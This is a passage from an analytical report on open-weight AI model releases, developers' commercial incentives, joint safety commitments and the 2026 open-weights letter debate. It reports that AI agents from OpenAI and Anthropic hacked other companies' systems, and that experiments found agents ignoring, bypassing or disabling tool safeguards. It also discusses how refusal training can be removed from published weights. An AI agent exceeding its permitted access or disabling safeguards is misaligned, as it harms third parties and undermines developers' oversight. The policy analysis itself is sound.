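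Cloud companies have similar reasons to favour open models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Meta's Muse Spark Open through their cloud services, as do several smaller hosts. The three companies can charge for the computing power the model uses without having paid to train it. Google therefore profits from other companies' open models while keeping Gemini closed.

Microsoft has a commercial interest in both open-weight and closed models. It publishes small open-weight models and rents out computers that run other developers' open-weight models, but it is also a major investor in OpenAI and sells OpenAI's closed models. Its framework measures a new model partly against current open-weight ones, so the framework could become more permissive as those improve. Microsoft's cloud business gives it little reason to slow that improvement.

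### Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers

The French company Mistral sells access to its models and helps businesses run them on their own systems. Publishing weights appeals to European customers who do not want to depend on an American supplier, but it helps sales only if the model is competitive. In October 2026 Mistral announced Mistral Large 4, with a score of 38 on Artificial Analysis' general index. Meta published a stronger model before Mistral had published the weights.

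In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that Mistral had published a framework for screening users' requests but, unlike many of its competitors, had not published one for testing models for dangerous capabilities. Mistral had also reportedly committed to the European Union's voluntary code of practice, which advises developers to adopt basic safety measures before releasing any general-purpose model, open or closed.

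Elon Musk's xAI keeps its newest Grok models closed but has published the weights of some older ones. It released the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, for instance, the month after it launched Grok 4. The company gives up little revenue by releasing a model it has already replaced.

Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish the weights of their flagship models and still sell access to them. Some customers prefer the developer's own service because it is convenient, and a developer that sells access before publishing the weights briefly has no competing hosts. Publishing also helps these companies abroad, because a foreign business that refuses to send its data to China may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own computers. Lambert finds that Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese ones of the same size and performance, so a Chinese company that kept its model closed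 would probably find it even harder to win customers in the West.

Alibaba's position is more like Google's. It rents out computing power in China and elsewhere, and people who build on its free Qwen models may become customers. But it didn't publish the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model when it appeared in September 2025, and sold access to it instead.

Z.ai helped write the safety framework by Tse and colleagues. Moonshot AI filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which is a more concrete sign of caution. But neither company has kept a leading model closed for more than a few weeks for safety reasons.

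### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is suspicious of closed developers that warn about open weights. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that he and other critics say closer scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture. In their view, rules meant to make AI safer would protect the largest companies by making it harder for others to release competing models.

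This could happen without a ban. If a law required each new model to pass tests that cost $20 million, Anthropic could easily pay, but a start-up might have to give up. A law could also require safeguards, such as monitoring, that only a closed developer can provide. And if governments treat distillation as theft, companies might avoid open-weight models for fear of legal trouble, even those trained independently.

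The critics are right that closed developers have a financial interest. OpenAI and Anthropic have asked the US government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Successful action would protect their sales as well as slow the spread of dangerous abilities. Their opponents also have something to gain. Zuckerberg wants Washington to remove what he considers hurdles for American open models, including disadvantages in access to training data, and Nvidia wants to sell chips.

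Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the accusation in July 2026, writing that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and supports proposals that would exempt weaker models developed by start-ups and universities.

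This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants a ban, but a less complete answer to the charge that it wants rules that favour its own products. A closed model with dangerous knowledge of biology might pass a test because its filters block the relevant requests. The same model with published weights would fail the same test because anyone could remove the filters, so only the closed developer could sell its model.

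That outcome is unequal, but it reflects a real difference in how much control the two developers have. A better sign of capture would be a rule that burdens competitors without reducing the danger, such as expensive tests for models too weak to help an attacker. Amodei rejects such rules. Two of his other proposals, tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against distillation, would slow some of Anthropic's competitors. He defends both mainly as ways to prevent authoritarian governments from gaining military superiority. Both would help Anthropic whether or not he is sincere, so his support for them isn't evidence of his motives.

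Anthropic's support for rules that would cost it money is better evidence that it is not interested only in revenue. In Massachusetts, the company endorsed a bill that would have required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and allowed the attorney general to sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements. A company interested only in revenue might still accept such costs if they hurt competitors more, but Anthropic was asking for a stricter law than its closest competitor wanted.

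### How much the incentives explain

If money alone determined what developers publish, companies that sell access to their models would keep the best ones closed, companies that sell chips or computing would support open models, and companies with weaker models would publish more than the leaders. Most of the table fits this pattern, as does Meta's recent history. Meta withheld Muse Spark when it was beginning to seek paying customers, and published a version once better models were available for free.

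Much of this would also happen if the companies cared only about safety. A model that is weaker than those people can already download adds less risk than one that is stronger, so a cautious developer would also publish its weaker model and keep the stronger one. OpenAI's decisions to publish gpt-oss and withhold Astra fit either motive. Telling the motives apart requires cases in which safety and money favor different decisions.

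Z.ai waited two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3, a model trained to find software flaws, although a long delay would have been more cautious. Meta's position has also changed. Zuckerberg promised to be careful in July 2025 and promised more open releases in August 2026, although models had become much more dangerous in between. Better testing could justify some of that change, but Meta's commercial position explains the timing more simply.

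Moonshot AI's decision to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro is harder to explain. The model scored so close to the best closed models that the company could plausibly have sold it as an exclusive product for a long time. A company that publishes only because it trails its competitors should have begun to withhold its weights at that point. Moonshot AI may have decided that it still needed to publish them to win over foreign customers. Sales alone also do not easily explain why it filtered the training data, although it may have hoped to avoid restrictions on the model.

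Incentives are much worse predictors of what companies say about policy. Google and OpenAI depend on closed models much as Anthropic does, yet they signed the July 2026 letter supporting open weights and Anthropic did not. Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese open models, which compete with Claude on price, although a company that cared only about revenue should have welcomed one. Incentives also don't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic wanted different laws in Massachusetts when their businesses are so similar.

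Commercial explanations for these choices have no predictive value, because one could be invented afterwards for any choice. Google rents out computers for open models, OpenAI publishes a few of its own, and Anthropic may benefit from a reputation for caution. A simpler explanation is that signing a letter costs very little, so companies can do it out of conviction, to please Washington or to avoid criticism. Publishing the weights of a leading model could cost billions. What a company does with its best model is therefore a better guide to its interests than what it says about openness, and a promise to withhold weights is most credible when the company would have withheld them anyway.

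### A game with two developers

Developers might all be worse off after publishing and still publish. A simple game shows how. The numbers are purely illustrative.

Two developers, A and B, each have a dangerous model and must decide whether to publish it. A developer that publishes gains 2, in customers and influence. But misuse also harms both developers, for instance through attacks on their own systems, damage to the industry's reputation or harsh new laws. The first release does 1.5 of harm to each developer, whichever one publishes, and the second does a further 1 to each.

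If only A publishes, A ends with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and B ends with −1.5. If both publish, each ends with 2 − 1.5 − 1 = −0.5. The table gives the results for this case and two variations.

| Choice | Second release costs 1 | Second release costs 0.2 | An outsider has already published, and each further release costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither publishes | 0 each | 0 each | −1.5 each |
| One publishes | Publisher +0.5, other −1.5 | Publisher +0.5, other −1.5 | Publisher −0.5, other −2.5 |
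| Both publish | −0.5 each | +0.3 each | −1.5 each |

In the first case, A does better by publishing, whether or not B does. If B holds back, A gets 0.5 instead of 0, and if B publishes, A gets −0.5 instead of −1.5. B reasons the same way, so both publish and each loses 0.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both would gain from an agreement to hold back, but each would be tempted to break it, so they would need a way to verify and enforce it.

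The second case is closer to what people mean when they say that another release adds little marginal risk. If the second release lowers each developer's payoff by only 0.2, both end with 0.3, which is better than the 0 they would get by holding back, so they have no reason to agree on restraint. These payoffs leave out the harm to people outside the two companies, who may still suffer a great deal in an attack. Developers who profit from publishing cannot be expected to protect those people by agreement, so protecting them takes a law, or liability that makes developers pay for more of the harm.

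In both cases, the two developers gain from mutual restraint only if their releases together would make each of them lose more than the 2 it earns. The total loss to each is 2.5 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

Suppose that an outsider, which A and B cannot influence, has already published a comparable model. A and B each lose 1.5 before they decide anything. If each further release lowers each developer's payoff by 1, they each end with −1.5 whether both publish or both hold back, so the agreement that was worth 0.5 to each of them is now worth nothing. If each further release lowers each payoff by only 0.2, they each end with 0.1 if both publish and −1.5 if both hold back, so an agreement would leave both worse off.

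The result changes if the outsider can join the agreement. In this example, it has the same payoffs as A and B and has not yet published. If all three publish, each ends with 2 − 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −1.5, and if all three hold back, each ends with 0. An agreement among all three is therefore worth 1.5 to each, but an agreement between only A and B achieves nothing while the third publishes. Each developer is still tempted to cheat, because it gets 0.5 instead of 0 if it publishes while the others hold back.

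Actual developers have less in common than A and B. A company that sells closed models might lose more in sales than it gained by publishing, so it would hold back even without an agreement. It would benefit if others promised to do the same, and would give up nothing in return. This helps to explain why competitors distrust closed developers that call for common limits, even when the limits would make everyone safer. Nvidia is in the opposite position. If it earned 2 from every release by any developer and suffered the same harm as the others, two releases would leave it with 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, and it would lose that 1.5 under an agreement to hold back. The agreement would have to include the companies that gain most from publishing, which have the least reason to sign.

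## The forms that joint positions take

Companies that gain from publishing weights have signed agreements with companies that keep theirs private. Meta and Nvidia joined Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in a safety accord at the White House in September 2026. Meta and Nvidia could sign easily because the accord does not require any company to withhold a model's weights.

A joint position is any public statement, standard, commitment or arrangement that several developers adopt together. Most take one of five forms, which vary considerably in how much they oblige developers to do.

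| Form | Who joins | What they promise | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to lawmakers | Companies or prominent individuals | Nothing; they ask governments to act or to hold back | Nobody | There is no promise to break |
| Technical guidance | Members of an industry body | Nothing binding; they agree on definitions and methods | Nobody | Nothing |
| Information sharing | Companies with a common problem | To pass on what they find | The other participants | Possibly the loss of the others' information |
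| Commitment made with a government | Companies the government brings together | Tests, safeguards or audits | Mostly the companies, sometimes an auditor | Bad publicity, and perhaps a stricter law later |
| Staff petition | Employees | Nothing on their employer's behalf | Nobody | There is no promise to break |

### Letters and alliances for openness

Supporters of open models organised early, with a joint statement on AI safety and openness that Mozilla published in October 2023, as governments prepared for the first international AI safety summit in Britain. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was among about 70 initial signatories. They accepted that people can abuse open models but said the same of proprietary ones, and argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They also warned governments that hasty regulation could concentrate power in a few companies.

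The statement defended publication in general and set no level of danger at which a developer should stop. The lack of a threshold mattered little in 2023, when downloadable models were weak. The statement also did not mention that a developer can repair or withdraw only a closed model.

In December 2023 IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance to promote open AI, with more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including the chipmakers AMD and Intel and many universities. The alliance planned to build shared tools and safety tests and to argue its case to policymakers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which had set up the Frontier Model Forum with Microsoft five months earlier, were not among the founders. The industry therefore had one body for openness and another for the safety of the most advanced models. This division ended when Meta later joined the Forum too.

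In July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive led a letter in support of open weights. Like the Mozilla statement, it appealed to governments and did not require its signatories to publish anything.

### Shared thresholds for biological risk

Technical guidance deals more directly with the decisions a developer makes before a release. In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* compared the frontier safety frameworks of six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six used some version of the same threshold, which a model crosses if it gives people with limited scientific training significantly more help in obtaining, producing or using a biological weapon than is available elsewhere.

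The companies agreed less than this suggests, because they measured models against different baselines. Anthropic used the online resources of 2023, OpenAI used the tools of 2021, and Amazon used publicly available research and tools. A new model that helps a novice no more than an already available open-weight model might stay below Amazon's threshold but exceed OpenAI's, since nothing comparable existed in 2021.

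The Frontier Model Forum saw the problem but left the choice open because it thought a fixed year might eventually be too inflexible. Meta adopted a fixed baseline in April 2026. The Forum's discussion may have influenced that change, though Meta could have reached the same view on its own.

The companies also assumed different attackers in their frameworks. Anthropic assumed people with a basic scientific education, enough money and up to a year to work. Microsoft's "High" level covered helping a medium-skilled person with a known weapon, and its "Critical" level covered making this significantly easier for a low-skilled person. None of the companies defined how much help is "significant", and the Forum suggested that agreeing on a definition might be useful.

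The Frontier Model Forum attaches no fixed consequence to crossing the threshold. It recommends using the threshold mainly to decide whether a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards, since an attacker needs a laboratory and materials as well as knowledge. This advice is workable for a closed model, but the developer of an open-weight model has few stronger safeguards to add, so the cautious response would often be to keep the weights private. The Forum does not draw that conclusion, and its paper on thresholds never mentions open-weight models.

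### Safeguards that assume a closed model

Two months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) listed five groups of safeguards that developers use or might use against biological misuse. The table's last column adds what happens to each group once the weights are public.

| Group | Examples | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what the model can do | Filtering training data, removing knowledge after training | Filtering partly survives; further training can restore removed knowledge |
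| Limits on how it behaves | Training it to refuse | Users can train the refusals away |
| Monitoring and intervention | Automatic filters, watching for suspicious patterns, slowing down suspect users | The developer cannot apply them to other people's copies |
| Control of access | Staged access, identity checks, blocking sanctioned countries | Ends for anyone with a copy |
| Defences outside the model | Screening DNA orders, vetting laboratory staff | Unaffected |

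Nine of the 15 technical safeguards in the first four groups are forms of monitoring or access control. All nine work only on a service that the developer or another host controls.

The Frontier Model Forum also marked the safeguards that every member's framework mentioned. The only two were refusal training and automatic monitoring of requests and answers, and a competent user who has the weights can get around both. Filtering the training data has held up better against such users, but only some frameworks mentioned it.

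The Forum gave open weights some attention. It noted that refusal training may be less robust in open-weight models and in closed models that customers can fine-tune. More importantly, it warned that a company's safeguards on its own models may become obsolete once other developers train equally capable models without safeguards. It therefore argued for defences that do not depend on the model, such as screening DNA orders. Such screening was not legally required in 2025, and some suppliers did not do it.

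Supplier screening is probably the most useful part of the guidance for open-weight models. A supplier that refuses to make a dangerous sequence stops the customer whether the advice came from Claude, Kimi or a textbook. But screening shifts much of the work from AI developers to companies that sell biological materials, and the Forum's members can only encourage those companies to screen orders.

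The Forum's members mostly sell access to their models, so its emphasis on closed models is natural. It presented the list as a survey of options, without recommending a combination, and said that the right safeguards depend on how people get access to a model. But most of the industry methods on the list are unavailable to a developer that wants to publish weights responsibly.

### Agents that use biological tools

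Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a paper from the second half of 2026, deals with a newer danger, that AI agents could help non-specialists use biologists' AI tools. These tools, which can for instance predict the effects of genetic changes, are hard for an outsider to operate. An agent is a model that plans and carries out a series of tasks with other software. It can choose a suitable tool, prepare the data and interpret the results, and it might also help someone rebuild a tool whose makers had restricted access to it.

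The Forum writes that such concerns "may be heightened" with open-weight models, because people could modify them or connect them to other tools in ways that avoid safeguards. That sentence is its only discussion of open weights. The Forum suggests measures such as restricted access, extra authorisation, logging and human review for higher-risk work, but anyone running an open-weight agent can leave all of these out.

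According to the Frontier Model Forum, recent experiments suggest that agents may ignore, bypass or disable safeguards built into individual tools. The Forum concludes that protection has to cover the model, the software that directs it, the tools and the services they run on. With an open-weight agent, the user controls the model and the software that directs it. Most of the protection would therefore have to come from tool makers, who can still restrict downloads of their software, and automated laboratories, which can still check their customers.

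The Forum suggests that developers test whether a model can reconstruct a restricted tool or restore data that its makers filtered out. This applies equally to open-weight models, because a developer can run the test before publishing the weights and keep them private if the result is alarming.

### Why rivals could agree about distillation

In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum about attempts to copy their models, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). They are targeting distillation that breaks their terms of service, especially by Chinese competitors.

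Sharing information about accounts used to copy models is much easier than agreeing to withhold weights. If OpenAI discovers a network of false accounts, it loses almost nothing by warning Anthropic, which may be dealing with the same people. A copier can divide its requests among several companies so that none of them sees the full pattern, so each company has a reason to want the others' records. Blocking these accounts may lose a company some sales, but it would lose much more by helping a competitor copy its model. The arrangement mainly hurts companies outside it.

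Companies that warn each other about suspicious accounts also have little incentive to cheat. In the two-developer game, each developer could gain customers by publishing while the other held back. Here, a company that stopped reporting would save only a little effort, and the others could stop warning it in return, so the arrangement doesn't need an inspector or a court to enforce it.

The reported arrangement does not limit what its participants publish, but it could affect other developers' open-weight models, many of which come from the Chinese companies whose distillation it is meant to stop. If those models get part of their ability from distillation, better detection should make them lag further behind closed models. There is little sign of that so far. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro came close to the best closed models about six months after the sharing began, although the lag might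 have been shorter still without it. Detection also does not prevent distillation from open-weight models.

The same channel could carry warnings about misuse. In its 2025 survey of safeguards, the Frontier Model Forum proposed secure networks for reporting suspicious activity and newly observed ways of misusing AI. Two companies might each notice part of one customer's attempt to plan a biological attack. But they would see it only if the customer used their services, so these warnings too would protect mainly against misuse of closed models.

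### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

Governments have brought together broader groups of companies. Seven made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second group in September. The companies promised to protect unreleased weights from theft and agreed that it was vital to release weights only intentionally and after considering the security risks. Few other joint texts mention releasing weights, but a company could satisfy that clause by considering the risks and publishing anyway.

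In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai (then called Zhipu). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. In it, the company had to state what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. If safeguards could not keep the risk below that level, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model.

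The only reference to weights in the Seoul commitments is a request that companies secure unreleased ones. But the promise not to deploy is the strongest limit on publication in any of these texts, because publishing a model's weights is a way of deploying it. A company that took the promise seriously would have to judge a model by the safeguards that still work after publication, and keep the weights private if there were too few.

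However, each company sets its own threshold and decides for itself whether a model has crossed it. The sixteen signatories also did not include Moonshot AI, DeepSeek or Alibaba, which are now important developers.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The American government has since pursued two voluntary arrangements. In August 2026 it invited companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to review a draft framework for vetting the most advanced models before release. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that only participating companies would see the details. Such vetting matters most for open-weight models, but outsiders cannot tell whether the framework treats publishing weights differently from selling access.

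The second arrangement is a public one, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. xAI is now part of SpaceX, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Neither Mistral nor any Chinese developer took part.

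The document is under 400 words long. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four commitments, under which each company will:

1. Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
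2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
4. Appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and receive the reports.

The events that led to the accord help to explain why none of its four commitments mentions open weights. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the accord followed incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other companies' systems. The models were closed and did the damage while their own developers were running them, so the obvious remedy was better control inside the companies.

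Who drafts a joint position may also affect its content. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Zuckerberg proposed the accord at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. Zuckerberg had argued a month earlier against delaying American open-weight releases, so he was unlikely to propose limiting them.

Meta and Nvidia can only partly keep the accord's promises for the models they publish, because they cannot monitor other people's copies. The outside audit would also miss the most important question about a release, which is whether the company's rule for releasing models is safe. An auditor has to judge whether a company's controls work as intended. If a company's rule is to publish any model that helps attackers no more than its competitors' models do, the auditor may find that the company applied the rule perfectly, even if the rule is dangerous.

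The accord has no stated penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding", and Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to grade one another's homework. New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) reports that the French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish a company that failed to comply, but also thought companies could not simply ignore such promises while calls for regulation grew louder. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies that mislead consumers.

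Eight days before the signing, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, called for mandatory tests and independent reviews of the most advanced models, rather than promises alone. The United States, China, Britain, France and Russia did not join them, so most of the strongest developers are based in countries that stayed out.

In December the six companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aims to have held a board committee meeting. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet every deadline and still publish a powerful model's weights before an auditor had assessed its controls.

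### Petitions by staff

Employees can also take a joint position without their employers, as staff at AI developers did in July 2026 with a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Such a petition cannot commit a company to anything, but it has force because AI companies depend on a small number of skilled researchers who could easily find other work and who know more than outsiders about what the companies are building.

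How fast a company develops models is separate from whether it publishes their weights. A company could train new models slowly and publish every one of them. Slower progress at the closed companies would still delay dangerous open-weight models somewhat, to the extent that other developers rely on distillation or copy published methods. It would also give defenders more time, unless the open-weight developers used the slowdown to catch up.

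By September some company leaders were also calling for a slower pace. Duball names Amodei as the most vocal of them and notes that many of the developers behind these calls attended the White House meeting. The staff may have helped make the subject respectable, but none of the accord's four commitments limits how fast a company may develop its models.

### Which forms have changed conduct

Of the joint positions, the Seoul commitments are the most likely to have changed what companies do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before the summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, as the deadline arrived. Some of them might have done so anyway, but the timing suggests that a public promise with a deadline had an effect. The White House accord may have a similar effect now that it has deadlines, and by February 2027 it should be clear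 which companies have met them.

Sharing information about distillation also changed companies' behavior, since three competitors now cooperate in a way they did not before. The influence of the Frontier Model Forum's guidance is harder to trace, because its threshold for biological risk described what members had already written in their own frameworks. Letters are harder still to assess, because they are meant to keep lawmakers from acting, and a bill may fail for many reasons.

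No joint position has clearly led a developer to withhold or delay a model's weights. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for more safety tests, but it did so under a framework it had first published in 2023, before the Seoul commitments. Z.ai signed those commitments and later held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, but the reason it gave was the model's own potential for harm. Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, when it also hoped to sell access to its models. The Paris Call of November 2026 and the Dumfries House Principles of December are too recent to judge by later releases.

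Joint positions could still affect a release indirectly. Meta wrote its first framework after promising to do so at Seoul, and the current version limits which models it may publish. If Meta ever keeps a model's weights private because of those limits, the Seoul commitments will have contributed to that decision.

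## The July 2026 letter for open weights and Anthropic's refusal to sign

More than 270 companies and organisations signed the July 2026 letter in support of open weights. The letter places no obligations on its signatories, unlike the Seoul commitments, which limit what the sixteen companies that signed them may deploy. Anthropic did not sign the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply three days after it appeared. He agreed with much of the letter but disputed its points on safeguards and the balance between attackers and defenders.

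### From Kimi K3 to Amodei's reply

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July at a much lower price than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the US government were again seeking ways to keep Chinese models out of American businesses. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence. The White House had considered letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped those plans, but some of the most influential of them had since left.

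By 22 July, OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. The White House, meanwhile, defended open models in general but accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). The technology policy blog Techdirt (2026) doubts the accusation because Fable 5 had been available only briefly before Kimi K3 appeared.

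On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) credits Microsoft with organising it, though Nvidia's Jensen Huang became its public face by sharing it in his first post on X. OpenAI signed within about a day, Google signed over the weekend, and Amazon had joined by 2 August. Amodei published his reply on 27 July.

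The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises New York Times reporting that administration officials had debated sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. They dropped these ideas for the time being after an industry outcry, which included private lobbying by executives as well as the letter. Diplomacy may also have mattered, since industry officials expected no hard measures before Xi Jinping's September visit. In August the White House finished its framework for vetting models before release. The framework explicitly does not restrict open models once they are released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

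### How many signed

Published totals range from 25 signatories to more than 270 because the list kept growing. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 on 25 July, already including OpenAI. The Chinese technology site IT之家 put the total at 35 the same day in *OpenAI加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至35家* (2026). The marketing news site PPC Land gives 77 and dates that figure to 24 July, but it probably belongs to about 27 July because the site's list includes Google, which was not among the original 25. Willison counted 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft's page for the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), gives more than 270 as of 3 August.

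Some of the signatories are closely connected. A Chinese commentary, 虎嗅网's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), points out that the original 25 included the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group, and Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, the investment firms that led its creation. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub both appear on the August list. The number of signatories shows how widely the industry opposed a crackdown, but many of these companies only use AI models and have no special knowledge of what an attacker could do with one.

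### What the signatories argue

The letter begins with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose software now supports most of the internet. Its argument about AI has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Open weights spread access to AI, strengthen competition, and give customers more control over their data and tools.
2. Open weights also carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified copies are hard to trace or reverse.
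3. Attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability.
4. When many people can examine a model, they can find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, as happened with open-source software.
5. Closed models can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.
6. Governments should therefore avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

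The signatories also ask for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for public investment in shared data sets and evaluation tools. They defend distillation as a normal technique and want narrow legal measures against unlawful copying.

The first premise is well supported, but most of the benefits it describes come from fairly modest models. The signatories recommend keeping the most capable models for the hardest problems and using efficient, specialised ones for everything else. A clinic that wants a cheap model to summarise records does not need one that can break into a corporate network. The case for publishing the most capable models therefore depends mainly on the claims about defence, inspection and single points of failure.

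The conclusion is also weaker than it first appears, because hardly anyone favours premature restrictions and the signatories give no test for when a restriction would be timely. They do say that openness allows for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard suits fraud much better than biological weapons, because the first demonstrated harm from a biological weapon could be a pandemic.

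### What the letter leaves out

The signatories discuss only attacks on computer systems, where their argument is strongest, and never mention biological weapons. They name no capability that should lead a developer to keep a model's weights private. They also don't mention that users can train a model's refusals away, which affects how much protection the safeguards in their fourth premise provide.

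Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that the letter also does not directly mention China or Moonshot AI, even though it appeared four days after the reports of a possible ban on Chinese models. This vagueness probably made the letter easier to sign. Mistral publishes many of its models and Google keeps Gemini closed, yet both could endorse the letter because it does not specify which models a company should publish.

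### What Amodei concedes and what he disputes

Amodei agrees that open weights expand access and give customers greater control, and that they strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He endorses the signatories' remedy for unlawful distillation. He leaves open whether open-weight models are riskier than closed ones, and says the question should be decided by testing.

He worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States does and use it for permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He writes that whether anyone publishes the weights is irrelevant to that danger, and that the worst model might be one that a government trains in secret. His second concern is misuse for cyberattacks and biological attacks.

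He reads the letter as claiming that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He rejects both claims and thinks the opposite is at least as likely in each case.

The signatories wrote only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety and that defenders need comparable models. They did not claim that defenders gain more from these models than attackers do, but their argument depends on something close to that. If publishing a model helps attackers more, it can leave defenders worse off even though they now have the same model. Amodei is therefore disputing an unstated premise of the letter.

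Each side is partly right about safeguards. Published weights let the researchers at Waterloo and FAR.AI study models' built-in safeguards closely, but also defeat every one they tested. PPC Land reports that Amodei supports his side with a footnote quoting the UK AI Security Institute on the removal of safeguards.

### Attack and defence in biology

Amodei gives biology as an example of a field that favours attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. To show how long a defence takes, he cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that funded and distributed Covid vaccines.

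Those vaccines help to explain why AI might not help both sides equally. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020. American regulators first authorised a Covid vaccine in December, and vaccinating most adults took much of the following year. Most of the time went on trials, manufacturing and distribution, and a better language model can do much less to shorten those stages than to speed up design.

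Delays of that length are dangerous because outbreaks can grow exponentially. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack infects 100 people and the total doubles every week. After 13 weeks, about 820,000 people would have been infected (100 × 2¹³). A vaccine that arrived after a year would be far too late to contain such an outbreak, even if AI had designed it quickly.

Less is known about how much a model would help the attacker. If would-be attackers mainly lack knowledge, a capable model removes their biggest obstacle but leaves the defenders' obstacles in place. If they mainly lack laboratory skill, equipment or the wish to kill on that scale, the model helps them much less. Amodei cites no study showing that an attack would be quick or the materials easy to get, and Techdirt dismisses the worry as fear-mongering without much evidence. Techdirt's dismissal goes too far given how well leading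 models now do on biology tests, though those tests do not measure what an amateur could do in a laboratory.

Besides vaccines, defences include screening DNA orders and having hospitals look for unusual infections. Masks and cleaner indoor air protect against viruses that nobody has yet identified. These measures could greatly reduce an attacker's advantage.

Few of these defences require anyone to download a model, so the signatories' third premise is much weaker in biology than in cyber security. A security team can use the attacker's model to find the same flaws and fix them first, but a health agency with that model still has to find the outbreak and vaccinate or otherwise protect the population. Open-weight models help vaccine researchers when closed models refuse their legitimate questions, but developers of closed models could meet much of that need by giving vetted laboratories fuller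 access.

### Whether AI models are like open-source software

Techdirt compares Amodei's doubts about safeguards to an old warning from critics of open-source software, that attackers would find flaws by reading the code. It argues that in practice people fix flaws in open code faster, while flaws in secret code can remain for years, and that there is no good reason to expect AI to be different.

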